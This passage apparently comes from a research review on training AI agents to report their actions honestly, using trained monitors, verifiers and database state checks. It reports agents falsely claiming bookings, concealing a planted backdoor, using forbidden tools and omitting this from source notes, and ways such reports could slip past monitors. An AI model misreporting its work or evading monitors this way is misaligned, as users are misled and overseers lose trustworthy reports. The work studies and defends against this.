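The assistant that always says "booked" lies in 30% of conversations, and its evaluation error is 8.1 higher than the honest assistant's. The theorem therefore requires $0.3\lambda c > 8.1$, or a penalty above 27. This is more than three times the 8 found earlier, because the theorem gives a sufficient condition rather than the smallest penalty that works. Its proof leaves out the 5.7 points of true return that the dishonest assistant loses. That loss reduces its advantage in observed return from 8.1 to 2.4, and dividing 2.4 by 0.3 gives the earlier figure of 8.

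A real verifier makes mistakes. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap, over all trajectories and reports, between its average score and the correct score. A correct report should score at least $c$ more than an incorrect one. Errors can lower the correct report's average score by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise the incorrect one's by at most $\varepsilon$, so a gap of at least $c - 2\varepsilon$ remains. Theorem 2 shows that the guarantee still holds if $\varepsilon < c/2$, which keeps this gap positive, and the penalty is large enough.

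Suppose $c = 1$ and the agent was honest. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, reporting no problem scores at least −0.4 and a false accusation at most −0.6, so the monitor does best by clearing the agent. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, a false accusation can score higher. If the agent lied, the correct and incorrect scores are $2c$ apart before verifier error, so the monitor still does best by exposing the lie. A moderately unreliable verifier is therefore more likely to produce false accusations than missed deceptions.

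Verifier error also raises the penalty the theorem requires. With $c = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, the guaranteed margin on each lie falls from 1 to 0.2, and the booking example could need a $\lambda$ above 135 instead of 27.

### Making accusations easy to check

Li and colleagues require an accusation to quote what the agent did, provide up to four quotations as evidence, and explain in one sentence why the two conflict. For a failed booking, the monitor could quote "your flight is booked" and the tool's error. A program first checks that the quotations appear word for word in the record. The verifier, a language model, then judges whether they support the accusation. It is instructed to ignore confident wording, which had apparently misled Advani's judges. Such a verifier would probably have rejected the Llama monitor's explanations in Kezendirane's last test.

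Both checks made a large difference in the search task described below. The verifier approved 50.6% of invalid accusations without the program and rejected 87.1% of valid ones without written reasoning. In both cases the agent kept breaking the rules almost every time.

The complete verifier, run on three different models, had estimated errors between $0.18c$ and $0.49c$, all within the theorem's limit. These estimates don't show that the theorem's condition held, because each is twice the larger of two average error rates, whereas $\varepsilon$ is the worst error on any single case. If a verifier always rejected accusations about one kind of lie, its average error could still be low while $\varepsilon$ reached $2c$.

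In each round of training, the monitor gets several updates based on the verifier's scores, then the agent gets one update with GRPO. Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure reaches equilibrium under strong assumptions, but acknowledge that convergence in practice is an open problem.

### Role-playing, search and shopping

The researchers tested the method on agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters in three tasks:

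- In role-playing, the agent's instructions include a private log of something it did wrong, such as leaving a backdoor in a client's website. The client then asks why hackers got in. A reward model scores the reply.
- In search, the agent answers factual questions and names its sources. It has a lookup tool that returns the correct answer but is off limits according to its documentation. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.
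- In shopping, the agent looks for a product that matches a request, with two forbidden tools that make this easier. The reward depends on the product it buys.

For search and shopping, training against the monitor began with agents that had already learned to use the forbidden tools. These are the results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Role-playing: deception | Search: correct without the forbidden tool | Shopping: success without forbidden tools |
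|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Task reward and general safety data | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Agent monitors its own reasoning | 73.7% | 27.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives only a verdict | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Untrained monitor with verifier | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Trained monitor with verifier | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
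| Smaller trained monitor with verifier | 5.6% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

The trained monitor gave the best results for all three agents. In shopping, it beat the best alternative by an average of 39.8 percentage points, with a lead of 64.1 points for Qwen3-4B but only 5.4 for Qwen3-8B. The margins of error overlap for Qwen3-8B, so training the monitor may have added little there.

In role-playing, honesty lowered the reward model's score. Qwen3-8B was more deceptive after training with general safety data than after training with the monitor, but it scored higher (3.48 compared with 2.41).

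In the last row, a monitor with 3 billion parameters supervised the 8-billion-parameter agent. It caught less at first and needed more updates, but eventually did as well as the larger monitor. This is encouraging for developers who want to supervise strong agents cheaply. However, the verifier was still Qwen3-8B, the model the agent was built on, so the experiment does not show that weaker models alone can supervise a stronger one.

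The results also measure false reporting less directly than the word "deception" suggests. After training on the task reward alone, Qwen3-8B used the forbidden search tool on practically every question, but left this out of its source note on only 5.2% of them. The search and shopping scores therefore mostly measure whether the model obeys a rule about tools. The role-playing scores measure honesty, but they come from another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which agreed with people on 93.3% of 480 samples. With that much disagreement, the difference between 7.2% and 5.6% means little.

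None of the tasks included a failed tool call. A booking error stated in the record should be easy to handle, because the monitor can quote it. It would be harder to expose the agent that claimed to have read 240 proofs after opening one, because the evidence is 239 missing file openings, which the monitor can't quote.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) provides some evidence from more demanding work. It reports that a monitor updated throughout training raised the share of software problems that coding agents solved without a flagged shortcut from 36.5% to 65.0%. The same monitor decided which solutions counted as clean, so these figures may include solutions with shortcuts it did not recognise.

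### Checking the booking itself

A program can query an airline's database to check whether a booking exists, so a developer doesn't need a monitor to judge that. *SpeechGym* (2026) trains voice agents with a reward that uses this kind of check, taken unchanged from tau2-bench. The reward multiplies several pass-or-fail checks, such as whether the database matches the expected result and whether the agent's replies contain the required information.

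Querying the environment can also reveal failures that the trajectory doesn't show. *ProCredit* (2026) rewards agents for the share of required facts that hold in the environment, whether or not their tool calls returned successfully. If a booking tool confirmed a seat it had never reserved, a monitor reading the record would find nothing wrong, but a query would show no reservation.

*Learning What to Change* (2026), a paper about tutoring agents that update students' records, illustrates how much a check of the text alone can miss. In 180 trials before training, 93.9% of responses passed a content check, but only 51.1% left the records as they should be. The agents made forbidden changes in 84 trials. The paper therefore recommends checking that the requested updates happened, that protected records stayed the same, and that the agent gathered the necessary information before changing anything.

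A state check does not automatically reward honesty, however. These are the rewards for the two messages after a failed booking:

| Reward | False "booked" | Admission |
|---|---|---|
| The user's rating | 7 | −1 |
| The rating, plus 5 if the booking exists | 7 | −1 |
| 1 if the booking exists, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rating, minus 10 if the message claims a booking that does not exist | −3 | −1 |

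A bonus for real bookings gives the assistant a reason to make them, but doesn't discourage it from lying when a booking fails. Replacing the rating with the state check removes the advantage of lying, but honesty still earns no more reward than lying. Only the last reward favours admitting the failure, because it compares the assistant's message with the database.

That comparison requires knowing what the message claims. A developer could ask an AI judge to identify the claim, or require the assistant to start with a line saying "OK" or "FAILED", as in the instruction that Sethi and colleagues tested. A program could then compare this line with the database, catching nearly every false claim and rarely flagging an honest one, so a penalty slightly above 8 would make honest reports score higher than false ones. The user must see the line too, or the assistant could write "FAILED" for the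 program and "your flight is booked" for the user.

Like ratings collected after the departure date, this reward would sometimes penalise an assistant for passing on a false confirmation in good faith. It would also give the assistant a reason to look up the reservation before telling the user it is confirmed.

The main limitation is that a program can check only what a system records. An assistant that talks a user out of a trip claims no booking, so the query finds no contradiction. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that a check of the final state also misses the steps the agent took to reach it. Such a check would miss, for example, the wrong departure time that Kimi gave a customer.

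The checks can also be wrong. *Agent World Model* (2026) compared three rewards for training agents in synthetic environments. An AI judge that read only the trajectory gave the weakest results. A program that inspected the database did better, but sometimes rejected good work because the environment had faults. Giving the program's findings to an AI judge worked best, scoring higher than the program alone on all four reported measures for each of three model sizes.

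When there is no database to query, *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) uses a language model to infer, from the record of the conversation and tool calls, what the database would contain. A judge then checks the result. This extends state checks to more tasks, but the reward again depends on an AI model reading the record correctly.
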